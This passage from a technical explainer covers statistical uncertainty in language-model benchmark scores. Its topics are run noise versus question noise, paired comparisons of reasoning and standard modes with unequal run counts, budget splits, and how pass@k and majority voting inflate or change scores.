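Their text also gives the standard deviation between runs as 5 to 15 points, but in their results table it doesn't exceed 9 for any model on any benchmark. The range in the text may be the difference between the best and worst runs.

Repeating runs on one machine can miss variation from other sources. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and got average AIME scores that differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Ten runs on one cluster would not have revealed this difference, because they would all have shared whatever caused it.

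### Intervals with very few questions

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works on small benchmarks. They simulated models with known accuracy and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the interval missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%. It did worse with fewer questions.

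The formula fails completely when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The estimated variance is then zero, so the interval has no width. This happened on a real set of 15 problems from AIME 2025 and on a 20-question test of tool use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed score $A$ and $z=1.96$ is

$$\frac{A+\frac{z^2}{2N}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\pm\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}.$$

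For 15 right answers out of 15, this gives a range of 80% to 100% instead of exactly 100%. The choice of formula matters much less on larger benchmarks. In the invented reasoning run, with 136 right answers out of 200, the two intervals differ by less than half a percentage point at either end.

If a model solves all 15 problems in each of five runs, every problem's average is 1, so the usual standard error is still zero despite the repetition. Entering 75 right answers out of 75 into the Wilson formula would give a range of 95% to 100%, but this repeats the pooling error by treating the answers as if they came from 75 different problems instead of 15.

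### Temperature 0 and higher effort

Making a model less random does not necessarily reduce the need for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents at its recommended temperature and at 0, and the spread between runs was no smaller at 0. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation in the simpler of two test setups rose from 0.7 points at the recommended temperature to 1.2 at 0, though with ten runs at each temperature that increase could be chance.

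Outputs can still vary at temperature 0 because the probabilities can change slightly. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked only in the file where it predicted the code would be and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

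Lowering the temperature can also change the score being measured. In the same setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. The standard deviation was 1.0 points at both temperatures, so the lower temperature reduced the score by 11 points without making it more stable.

Even where temperature 0 removes run noise, question noise may rise by the same amount. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions, where the $p_i$ are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every $p_i$ above 0.5 becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. Run noise falls to zero, but question noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run is the same as before, and repetition can no longer reduce it. Sida Wang found a similar pattern when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of understanding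 code. Question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) has a larger set of repeats, covering 12 models and 10 prompting or search strategies on six tasks, with 30 runs per configuration. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini beat the next-best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of head-to-head runs. A tester who ran each model once would therefore have failed to put o4-mini ahead about one time in eight. If the two models' run scores have equal, roughly normal spreads, averaging five runs of each would reduce that to less than one time in 100. All 30 runs used the same questions, so these figures apply only to the ranking on those questions.

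In tests of several strategies, the spread at temperature 0 was about as wide as at 0.7, and sometimes wider. Potatmitis and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of three models from minimal to high, with ten runs at each setting. Higher effort used more tokens, but they found no drop in variance and no reliable gain in quality. They could have missed a moderate change in variance, because an estimate of spread from ten runs has a standard error of about a quarter of its value. Still, these results don't support the assumption that a reasoning mode needs fewer runs because its answers are more consistent.

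The "Run Noise" values in *ReasonBENCH* can't replace $V_R$ in the formulas above, because Potatmitis and colleagues compute them after rescaling the scores within each benchmark. They range from 0.58 for Gemini 3 Flash to 3.94 for Qwen3-235B. The paper also attributes only 0.6% of the variance among models to "pure repeat effects", but this appears to count only shifts that affect a whole run. Changes in individual answers from one run to the next would fall into the unexplained 26.7%.

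### What one run of one mode supports

The invented reasoning run scored 68.0% on 200 questions. For a claim about similar questions, one run is enough to compute the 95% interval, which is 68.0 ± 6.5 points. For a claim about these 200 questions, the interval depends on $V_R$, which we can't estimate from one run. The margin could be anything from zero, if the model would repeat every result, to ± 6.5 points, if all the questions are equally hard.

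Ratios of run noise to question noise from other work give a rough idea of the likely values. The table uses the median ratio on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark (0.34) and the ratio in Miller's example (2).

| Claim and number of runs | Ratio of 0.34 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, one run | ± 6.5 points | ± 6.5 points |
| Similar questions, five runs | ± 5.8 | ± 4.4 |
| These 200 questions, one run | ± 3.3 | ± 5.3 |
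| These 200 questions, five runs | ± 1.5 | ± 2.4 |

Most claims about a model are broader claims that extend beyond the benchmark's questions, because few people care about those particular questions. Sida Wang names some exceptions, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. In these cases, only the fixed set of questions matters, and run noise is the only source of chance error. The narrower claim, about the fixed set alone, also applies when someone asks whether a published score would come out the same again.

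One run therefore supports a statement such as "this mode gets roughly 60% to 75% of questions like these right". It doesn't show that the mode scores 68% rather than 66% on this benchmark, or that it reliably solves the 136 questions it got right. It may have got some of those right by luck, and some of the 64 failures may be questions it usually gets right.

A second run lets a tester start to separate the two kinds of noise. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a rough estimate of both, and they consider this a better reason to repeat a run than the small gain in precision. The estimate is very rough. With two or three runs on half of their problems, the estimated ceiling was off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, when the typical ceiling was only 0.34 above its minimum of 1. But after even one repeat, a tester can see how many answers changed and can give an interval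 for the fixed benchmark without using a ratio from someone else's test.

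## How much confidence is lost when the two modes have different run counts?

Running the standard mode five times and the reasoning mode once doesn't bias the gap between their mean scores. The expected value of a mean score is the true score for any number of runs, so the expected gap is the true gap regardless of the run counts. The counts affect only how far the measured gap is likely to be from the true gap.

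This holds as long as the tester fixes the counts in advance. Someone who reruns the reasoning mode after a disappointing first score, but stops after a good one, will overstate its advantage on average.

*Scientific Agents* (2026) compared a system prompt written for a particular profession with a baseline in three separate runs of the same 280 questions. The gaps were +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 points, an average of +0.7. A team with only one run of each could have reported any of the three gaps.

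### A formula with two run counts

Miller extends the split between question noise and run noise to the difference between two models, which can also be two modes of one model. Let $p_{S,i}$ and $p_{R,i}$ be the probabilities of a correct answer to question $i$ in standard and reasoning mode. When both modes answer the same $N$ questions, with $K_S$ standard runs and $K_R$ reasoning runs, the variance of the gap is

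$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar A_R-\bar A_S)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{K_S}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{K_R}\right).$$

- $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the run noise of each mode, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the questions.
- $\omega^2$ is the variance of $p_{R,i}-p_{S,i}$, which measures how much the effect of reasoning differs from question to question. If reasoning raised every probability by the same 5 points, $\omega^2$ would be zero.

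Each mode's run noise is divided by its own run count, so extra standard runs reduce the noise from the standard mode but not from the reasoning mode.

The minimum detectable difference is $(1.96+0.84)$ times the square root of this variance. An observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of observed gaps to exceed that threshold, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above it.

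Miller works through a case with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, assuming that $\sigma_S^2=\sigma_R^2=1/6$ and $\omega^2=1/9$. The table applies the formula to equal and unequal counts:

| Standard runs | Reasoning runs | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.3 points |
| 5 | 1 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.8 |
| unlimited | 1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.6 |
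| unlimited | unlimited | 6.6 |

(Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 for one and ten runs of each, a difference of rounding. Miller also attributes the value of 1/9 to a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of probabilities, but that correlation gives 1/12, and 1/9 corresponds to one third. With 1/12, the figures in the table would be 0.4 to 0.9 points lower.)

The four extra standard runs in a five-and-one design still improve precision, lowering the minimum detectable difference from 13.3 points to 11.1. Adding four reasoning runs would lower it to 8.4. A tester who kept the five-and-one design would need 75% more questions to reach the same precision.

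Further standard runs add very little. Two runs of each mode are as good as one reasoning run and an unlimited number of standard runs. This is true whenever the two modes have equal run noise, since $\frac12+\frac12=0+\frac11$. More generally, unequal counts are worth as much as

$$\frac{2K_SK_R}{K_S+K_R}$$

runs of each mode. Five and one are worth 1.7 runs of each, ten and one are worth 1.8, and no number of standard runs can raise the figure above 2.

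### Why repetition helps a comparison more

For a single score, question noise includes all the differences in difficulty between questions. In a paired comparison, the difficulty that both modes share cancels, so only $\omega^2$ remains. The run noise of the two modes adds rather than cancels, because the model's random draws in one mode are independent of its draws in the other.

Repeated runs can greatly reduce the variance of the gap between two modes, even on a benchmark where they do little for a single score. On the LeetCode problems that Zhou and colleagues used, run noise was typically 0.34 times question noise, so unlimited repetition would remove about 25% of a single score's variance. If two modes both had this ratio and their question-level probabilities had a correlation of 0.9, run noise in the gap would be 3.4 times $\omega^2$, and unlimited repetition of both modes would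 remove 77% of the gap's variance.

Sida Wang measured run noise and question noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise is usually larger in a paired comparison. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from run noise. The ratio was only about a sixth in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same model, tested on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per question, the better version in that comparison was 1.7 standard errors ahead, which is short of significance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions) of each model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

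Wang also estimated how large a gap has to be for significance at the 5% level on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models score about 50%:

| Analysis | One answer per problem | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing and averaging each help a little alone and a lot together. Pairing removes the shared difficulty, after which run noise is most of what is left. (These are thresholds for an observed gap. The true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time is about 1.4 times as large.)

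Wang compared different models, mostly with similar scores, but switching modes may affect questions less evenly. In the astronomy study, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 54 points on asteroids and very little on other alerts. An effect concentrated in one kind of question makes $\omega^2$ large, and more runs can't reduce it. Wang's pattern is more likely to hold when reasoning has a small effect on many questions.

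### A quick check for a published gap

Many papers print two scores and no question-level results. For a gap between single runs on the same $N$ questions, Wang suggests using the standard error of one score as an approximation:

$$\text{SE}(\text{gap})\approx\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy. The unpaired formula gives a result about 1.4 times as large. When scores are near 50%, the 95% interval extends about $98/\sqrt N$ points on either side of the gap, or 7 points with 200 questions and 3 points with 1,000. In the cybersecurity test where reasoning changed the result by one subtask out of 171, this rule narrows the interval from ± 10.5 points to about ± 7.4, which is still far too wide to show that reasoning makes no difference.

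The rule comes from a simple model of difficulty that fits Wang's data well. It assumes that both language models have the same probability of success on each question, and that these probabilities follow a U-shaped distribution, with most questions either easy or hard. For this distribution, question noise and run noise each make up half the variance of a single score, which is $p(1-p)$. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the question noise and doubles the run noise, so the variance of the difference is also $p(1-p)$.

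One exception is when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test. Every question is then about equally hard, so there is little shared difficulty to cancel and the noise is closer to the unpaired value. Wang also notes that answers with a written chain of thought departed from the rule at low temperature, which is grounds for caution when one of the two modes reasons.

The same model of difficulty can be extended to unequal counts by dividing each mode's run noise by its number of runs. The table applies it, and Miller's assumptions, to the invented benchmark of 200 questions, where the standard mode averaged 61.2% over five runs and the reasoning mode scored 68.0% in one:

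| Standard and reasoning runs | 95% interval, Wang's model | 95% interval, Miller's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | ± 6.6 points | ± 9.2 points |
| 5 and 1 | ± 5.1 | ± 7.7 |
| 5 and 5 | ± 3.0 | ± 5.8 |

The observed gap of 6.8 points is significant only in the column for Wang's model, which is more optimistic because it sets $\omega^2$ to zero, assuming that reasoning has the same effect on every question. Readers can't tell from the two printed averages which column is closer to the truth, but they could from the question-level results. With five runs of each mode, a gap of that size would be significant under either assumption.

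### Splitting a fixed budget

Unequal counts can be the best use of a limited budget. Suppose one run costs $c_S$ in standard mode and $c_R$ in reasoning mode. One more standard run reduces the noise term $\sigma_S^2/K_S$ by roughly $\sigma_S^2/K_S^2$, so each dollar spent on standard runs reduces it by $\sigma_S^2/(c_SK_S^2)$. If a dollar did more good in one mode than in the other, the tester could gain by moving money there. At the best split the two returns are equal, which gives

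$$\frac{K_S}{K_R}=\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_R}\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_S}}.$$

The number of runs for each mode should therefore be proportional to the standard deviation of its run noise divided by the square root of its cost per run. List, Sadoff and Wagner (2010) give the same rule for dividing people between treatment and control groups in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?*

Suppose a reasoning run costs 25 times as much as a standard run and the two modes are equally noisy. The best ratio is then five standard runs to each reasoning run. The table shows ways to divide a budget equal to the cost of 120 standard runs between the two modes. For each, it gives the remaining noise, $1/K_S+1/K_R$, as a multiple of one run's noise variance, and the minimum detectable difference under Miller's assumptions for 198 questions.

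| Standard runs | Reasoning runs | Remaining run noise | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1.01 | 10.5 points |
| 70 | 2 | 0.51 | 8.8 |
| 45 | 3 | 0.36 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.30 | 8.0 |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.43 | 8.5 |

(A tester can't make 4.6 runs, but the row shows what equal counts would give for the same money.)

The best split leaves about 30% less run noise than equal counts. The design with a single reasoning run is by far the worst in the table, with more than three times as much run noise as the best split. A second reasoning run removes most of that extra noise.

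List and colleagues point out that the cost difference has to be large before it matters much, because the best ratio of run counts is the square root of the cost ratio. At a ninefold cost the best ratio is three to one, and equal counts leave 25% more run noise than the best split. At a fourfold cost, equal counts leave only 11% more. The question noise $\omega^2$ doesn't affect the best ratio, but it makes the choice of ratio less important, as the last column shows.

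Five standard runs and one reasoning run are the best split when a reasoning run costs 25 times as much as a standard run and the budget covers the cost of 30 standard runs. The design is harder to defend at lower cost ratios. If a reasoning run costs less than three times as much as a standard run, two runs of each mode are both cheaper and more precise than five standard runs and one reasoning run. Two runs of each are also cheaper and more precise than ten standard runs and one reasoning run if a reasoning run costs less than eight times as much.

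All this assumes that run noise is equal in both modes, but the evidence on whether reasoning makes a model more or less consistent is mixed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Zhou and colleagues measured a run noise of 0.087 without thinking and 0.059 with it under their detailed prompt, and 0.071 and 0.057 under the shorter one, though the output limit in thinking mode changed partway through. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) found the opposite for the same model. Over three rounds of medical questions about images, at a temperature of 0.8 in both modes, thinking lowered consistency by 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. In Tang's test of commonsense questions, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking was the most consistent model.

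A modest difference in noise between the modes hardly changes the best ratio of runs. With Zhou and colleagues' figures for the detailed prompt, that ratio would be about 6 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 when one mode costs 25 times as much as the other. List and colleagues suggest a pilot experiment when the noise is unknown, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that a split based on a small pilot's noisy estimates can be less efficient than an equal one. Without good data on each mode's noise, it is safer to assume that both are equally noisy and adjust only for cost.

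### Two settings that should score the same

*The Price of Thinking* includes a comparison that can be used to measure how large a gap noise may produce. Moon had Claude Sonnet 5 answer the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. According to the documentation, the model uses high effort by default, so both conditions should have had the same true score. Moon also tested two other models once per problem.

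| Model and setting | Calls | Accuracy | 95% interval | Mean cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, effort set to high | 150 | 92.7% | 83.3% to 100% | $0.080 | $0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, effort left out | 150 | 91.3% | 81.3% to 98.7% | $0.070 | $0.077 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, effort left out | 30 | 93.3% | 77.9% to 99.2% | $0.023 | $0.025 |
| Claude Fable 5, effort left out | 30 | 100% | 88.4% to 100% | $0.216 | $0.216 |

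The explicit setting scored 1.3 points higher, or two more correct answers out of 150. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.7 to +4.7 points. Even with five runs of each setting, a gap of 3 or 4 points on these 30 problems would be weak evidence that two settings differ.

A single run of one setting would have made the comparison less precise. If the two settings are the same, $\omega^2$ is zero and only run noise remains. The interval of about ± 3.7 points would then widen to about ± 6.4 with five runs of one setting and one of the other, and to ± 8.2 with one run of each. Sonnet 5's results also varied little, with the outcome changing between repeated calls on only six of the 30 problems under either setting. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have more run noise per question.

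The interval for the gap is also much narrower than the intervals for the two scores, at 7 points wide compared with about 17 for each score. It would have been about 24 points wide if Sonnet 5 had answered different problems under each setting. It is narrower because the same problems were hard under both settings, and the widths imply a correlation of about 0.9 between the two sets of question averages. Miller recommends publishing this correlation so that readers can work out the paired standard error from the standard errors of the two scores.

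In the single-call rows, Terra's interval is 21 points wide with one run and Sonnet 5's is 17 points wide with five, but most of this difference comes from how Moon calculated them. Moon resampled the problems for Sonnet 5 and used an exact method for Terra, which tends to give wider intervals. The ordinary formula for one run gives Terra an interval about 18 points wide. Fable's interval is the narrowest of the four because it got everything right.

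Moon concentrated the repeat runs on the comparison the study had registered in advance, as Weston and colleagues did in their experiment on effort. Cost was not the reason for the single runs of Terra, since four more would have cost less than $3 in a session that cost about $30.

The cost results show the risk of relying on one interval. The explicit setting cost $0.010 more per call, about 15%, and the interval of $0.002 to $0.020 excludes zero. Two settings with the same documented behavior differed significantly in cost, although their median costs were almost identical ($0.042 and $0.041). The settings may differ in some undocumented way, the fixed order of the calls may have affected cost, or a few expensive calls may have produced the difference by chance. Moon acknowledges that such intervals can be unreliable with 30 problems and rare extreme costs.

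### A paired interval with one reasoning run

A tester doesn't need two runs of each mode to calculate a valid interval for the gap on similar questions. For each question, let $a_i$ be 1 if the single reasoning answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat p_{S,i}$ be the share of the standard answers that are right. The difference is $d_i=a_i-\hat p_{S,i}$. If the model got a question right in three of five standard runs and in the reasoning run, for example, $d_i$ is 1 − 0.6, or +0.4. With $\bar d$ as the average of these differences, the standard error is

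$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

This works because each question contributes one number, and the spread of those numbers includes every term in Miller's formula. A lucky or unlucky reasoning answer pushes some $d_i$ up or down, which widens the interval. The interval is wider with a single run than with five, but it still covers the true gap about 95% of the time on a reasonably large benchmark. If the questions come in related groups, the tester has to treat each group as a unit.

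Comparing the one reasoning run with each of the five standard runs and counting the result as 1,000 comparisons would repeat the pooling error described earlier. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every repeat gives the same answers, but the p-value keeps shrinking as the repeats accumulate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. Suppose that, of 200 questions, the reasoning mode alone gets 30 right and the standard mode alone gets 18 right. The p-value is about 0.08. Counting these same results five times would lower it to about 0.0001.

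The interval applies to the gap on similar questions. For the gap on these particular questions, the tester needs $\sigma_R^2$, which they can't estimate from one run. Wang's method for separating the two kinds of noise allows different run counts for the two models, but it divides by $K-1$ for each, so it needs at least two runs of both. Without $\sigma_R^2$, the tester also can't tell how much a second reasoning run would help. They can't tell which gains are dependable either, because the model may solve only a fifth of the time, even with reasoning, a question that it got right only in the reasoning run.

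### Shifts that affect a whole run

The paired interval also assumes that, within a run, random variation in the answer to one question is independent of random variation in the answers to others. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this by having small models answer the same questions 30 to 100 times. In 12 experiments where each answer had its own random seed, the number that determines the random draws, Ali found no sign that answers to different questions tended to be right or wrong together. Ali did find this pattern when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples. The test could have missed a pattern limited to a few questions, but its results support the assumption for independent requests under stable conditions.

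*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined the date that often appears in a model's system prompt. Moving the date forward by one day changed a single token and flipped some answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed together did. All the questions in a run normally share the same date, so a run on the next day is a slightly different test.

Scores can shift much more than this between runs. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), the average score of one model, K3, ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 between runs on the same 200 cases. If the cases varied independently, with scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the average between runs would be at most 0.035. Something must therefore have affected many cases at once to produce a spread of 0.39.

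If whole runs shift with variance $\tau_S^2$ in standard mode and $\tau_R^2$ in reasoning mode, the variance of the gap becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{K_S}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{K_R}\right)+\frac{\tau_S^2}{K_S}+\frac{\tau_R^2}{K_R}.$$

Adding questions doesn't shrink the last two terms. With only one reasoning run, all of $\tau_R^2$ remains. The question-level interval leaves it out, because a shift shared by all the questions looks the same as a real effect of reasoning.

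*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* also tests the run averages, three for each condition. It gives no p-values for comparisons between models, where the number of repetitions varied. A test on run averages usually needs at least two runs on each side to estimate the spread. With five standard runs and one reasoning run, the test has to assume that the reasoning mode varies as much as the standard mode. The reasoning score must then differ from the standard average by about 3.0 times the standard deviation between standard runs to be significant at the 5% level. If that standard deviation is 1.5 points, the gap has to be at least 4.6 points. With five runs of each mode, a gap of 2.2 points would be enough.

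Supporting a claim that two conditions perform equally well takes even more runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, studied this for methods of training models, where each run trains a new model. They reanalyzed a comparison with two runs per method, which had failed to show that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of showing this. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each.

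## When do extra attempts raise a score instead of measuring it?

Extra attempts raise a mode's expected score when several of them can produce one scored answer, or when someone keeps the best result. A mode with five chances at each question then has an easier test than a mode with one, which biases the gap between their scores instead of only making it less precise. Running a mode five times and averaging the results doesn't raise its expected score.

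### Four scores from the same answers

In this example, which uses invented figures, a model answers five questions five times each. A second model, trained to judge answers, rates the five attempts at each question without access to the solution and picks the highest-rated one.

| Question | Solution | The five answers | Correct | Most common | Scoring model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
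| 2 | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 | 20, 20, 15, 15, 15 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 9, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 30, 30, 30, 33, 28 | 0 | 30 | 33 |

These 25 answers give four different scores:

| Scoring rule | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy (avg@5) | each correct answer, out of 25 | 44% |
| Majority vote (cons@5) | the most common answer is correct | 40% |
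| Best-of-5 with a scoring model | the answer it picks is correct | 60% |
| pass@5 | at least one of the five is correct | 80% |

pass@5 is the highest because it only requires a correct answer to exist. Majority voting and the scoring model have to find that answer, so neither can ever beat pass@5 on the same attempts. The terms are not used consistently, though. Some papers write "best-of-n" for a choice made by a scoring model, and others for a choice made by a perfect checker, which is the same as pass@n.

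If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a question 10% of the time has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts and an 88% chance in 20.

Testers usually collect more attempts than they need and estimate pass@k from all of them. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, use the standard formula. With $n$ attempts at each of $N$ questions, $c_i$ of them correct on question $i$,

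$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. Question 4 above has one correct answer in five attempts. Six of the ten possible pairs of attempts don't include it, so its pass@2 is 40%. Averaged over all five questions, pass@k is 44% for one attempt, 60% for two, 70% for three, 76% for four and 80% for five.

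The formula is unbiased because every group of $k$ attempts is a fair sample of what $k$ attempts would produce. Using the observed success rate as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. For question 4, that estimate is 36%.

Majority voting doesn't keep improving in the same way. With many votes, the model gets a question right when the correct answer is its most common one, and wrong otherwise. If only two answers are possible, nine votes raise a 60% chance of success to 73% but lower a 40% chance to 27%. In the example, voting turned two correct answers to question 3 into a failure, which is why the voting score is lower than the mean accuracy.

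Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Code is hard to match this way because two correct programs may have few lines in common. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) proposes taking the shortest of a reasoning model's answers. This method needs neither matching answers nor a scoring model.

A tester can still measure any of these scores more precisely by repeating the measurement. For example, averaging five majority votes of 64 answers each takes 320 answers per question. Averaging more votes would make the estimate more precise, but using more answers in each vote would change which score the tester is estimating.

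### The Leipzig benchmark with equal attempts

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 attempts at each of its 100 questions and gave the Deep Think version three attempts. It reports that the ordinary version solved 40 questions at least once and Deep Think solved 56. Deep Think solved 16 more even though the ordinary version had nearly seven times as many attempts.

The paper groups the questions by how many of the 20 attempts succeeded, which is enough to estimate how many questions the ordinary version would have solved within three attempts. The pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one success in three attempts for each possible number of successes in 20. The table averages these chances within each group, assuming the numbers of successes are evenly spread across the group's range.

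| Correct runs out of 20 | Questions | Average chance of success in 3 attempts | Expected questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 12 | 0.34 | 4.0 |
| 5 to 9 | 8 | 0.74 | 5.9 |
| 10 to 14 | 5 | 0.94 | 4.7 |
| 15 to 19 | 10 | nearly 1 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Total | 100 | | about 30 |

This is approximate because the counts within each group are unknown. The even spread gives 416 correct runs, close to the actual 406. Across all possible counts that total 406, the expected number solved ranges from about 26 to 32.

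| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 20% | 47% | 27 points |
| Solved at least once, 3 attempts each | about 30 | 56 | about 26 questions |
| Solved at least once, 20 and 3 attempts | 40 | 56 | 16 questions |

The extra attempts therefore hide about ten questions of Deep Think's lead. The percentages of correct runs don't have this problem.

OpenAI's models show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions in 20 attempts and GPT-5.5 Pro solved 88 in three, a gap of 13. By the same method, GPT-5.5 would have solved about 64 in three attempts, which makes the gap about 24.

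The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, four more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini had more correct runs, 406 to 294. Claude solved 19 of those 44 questions in three or fewer of its 20 attempts. Someone who can ask repeatedly and check the answers easily might prefer Claude here, while someone who will ask once should prefer Gemini.

### Reruns, tools and the choice of questions

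In the Leipzig tests, when GPT-5.5 Pro produced no answer, the researchers reran it on the ChatGPT website, so all 300 of its attempts ended in an answer. They didn't rerun Deep Think, so 14, 17 and 19 questions went unanswered in its three runs. They warn that the two models' results can't be compared directly.

If reruns had turned all 50 of Deep Think's blanks into correct answers, its score would have risen from 47% to 64%, still well below GPT-5.5 Pro's 79%. If the new answers had been right as often as the existing ones, it would have reached 56%. Reruns could therefore account for at most about half of the difference between the two scores.

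Blank attempts matter even more when comparing the two versions of Gemini, because the ordinary version left so many. When it did answer, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 56% for Deep Think, so the blanks account for most of the 27-point gap. The questions it answered were probably easier than the rest, so rerunning the blanks would not have raised its score all the way to 49%. But rerunning them would have helped the ordinary version more than Deep Think.

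Tool access also differed. GPT-5.5 Pro could search the web and run code, but the researchers had turned both off for the single runs they made while collecting the questions. They repeated the benchmark with newer models in September 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search alone and 90 with web search and code execution. The run with code execution also used the maximum effort setting instead of "xhigh", so code execution may not explain the whole increase. Without code execution, the model often used up its token allowance on repeated searches, and it left 16 questions blank. Some older models had done worse with tools because they tried long brute-force calculations and timed out.

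How the researchers chose the questions also affects the gap. Contributors submitted a question only if at most three of five models solved it in a single run, and those five included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. A question could qualify because a model was unlucky in that run. As an extreme example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each question and a tester keeps only the questions the model misses. Its score on those questions is zero in the original run, but would be about 50% in a new one.

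| Model | Single run used to choose questions | Average of 20 later runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 15% |

All three scored higher in the later runs. GPT-5.5 rose 8 points, about three times its typical run-to-run noise of 2.7 points, estimated from the distribution of its correct runs. Selection is a likely reason, but the company Surge AI did the later runs and may have used different settings.

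Averaging new runs removes the bad luck, but the questions are still ones that were difficult for these particular models. GPT-5.5 Pro and Deep Think were not used to select the questions, so their lead here may be larger than on research-level mathematics in general, although they probably share many weaknesses with the ordinary versions.

In September, each configuration had one run, and two models ran in both an ordinary and a Pro mode. GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions in ordinary mode and 88 in Pro mode. It solved 85 in both modes, six only in ordinary mode and three only in Pro mode. The paired 95% interval for the 3-point drop is about ± 6 points, so the drop is not evidence that Pro mode is worse. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 in ordinary mode and 91 in Pro mode.

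Four questions defeated every model in September. Weaker models had already solved two of them in May, when they had 20 attempts each.

### Two launches in February 2025

A well-known dispute arose because one company's chart put majority votes beside single attempts. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 with reasoning on, and labeled the score cons@64. It was the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Data Phoenix compared the scores in xAI's chart with the score of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, which came from MathArena:

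| Model | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, reasoning | 77.3% | 93.3% |
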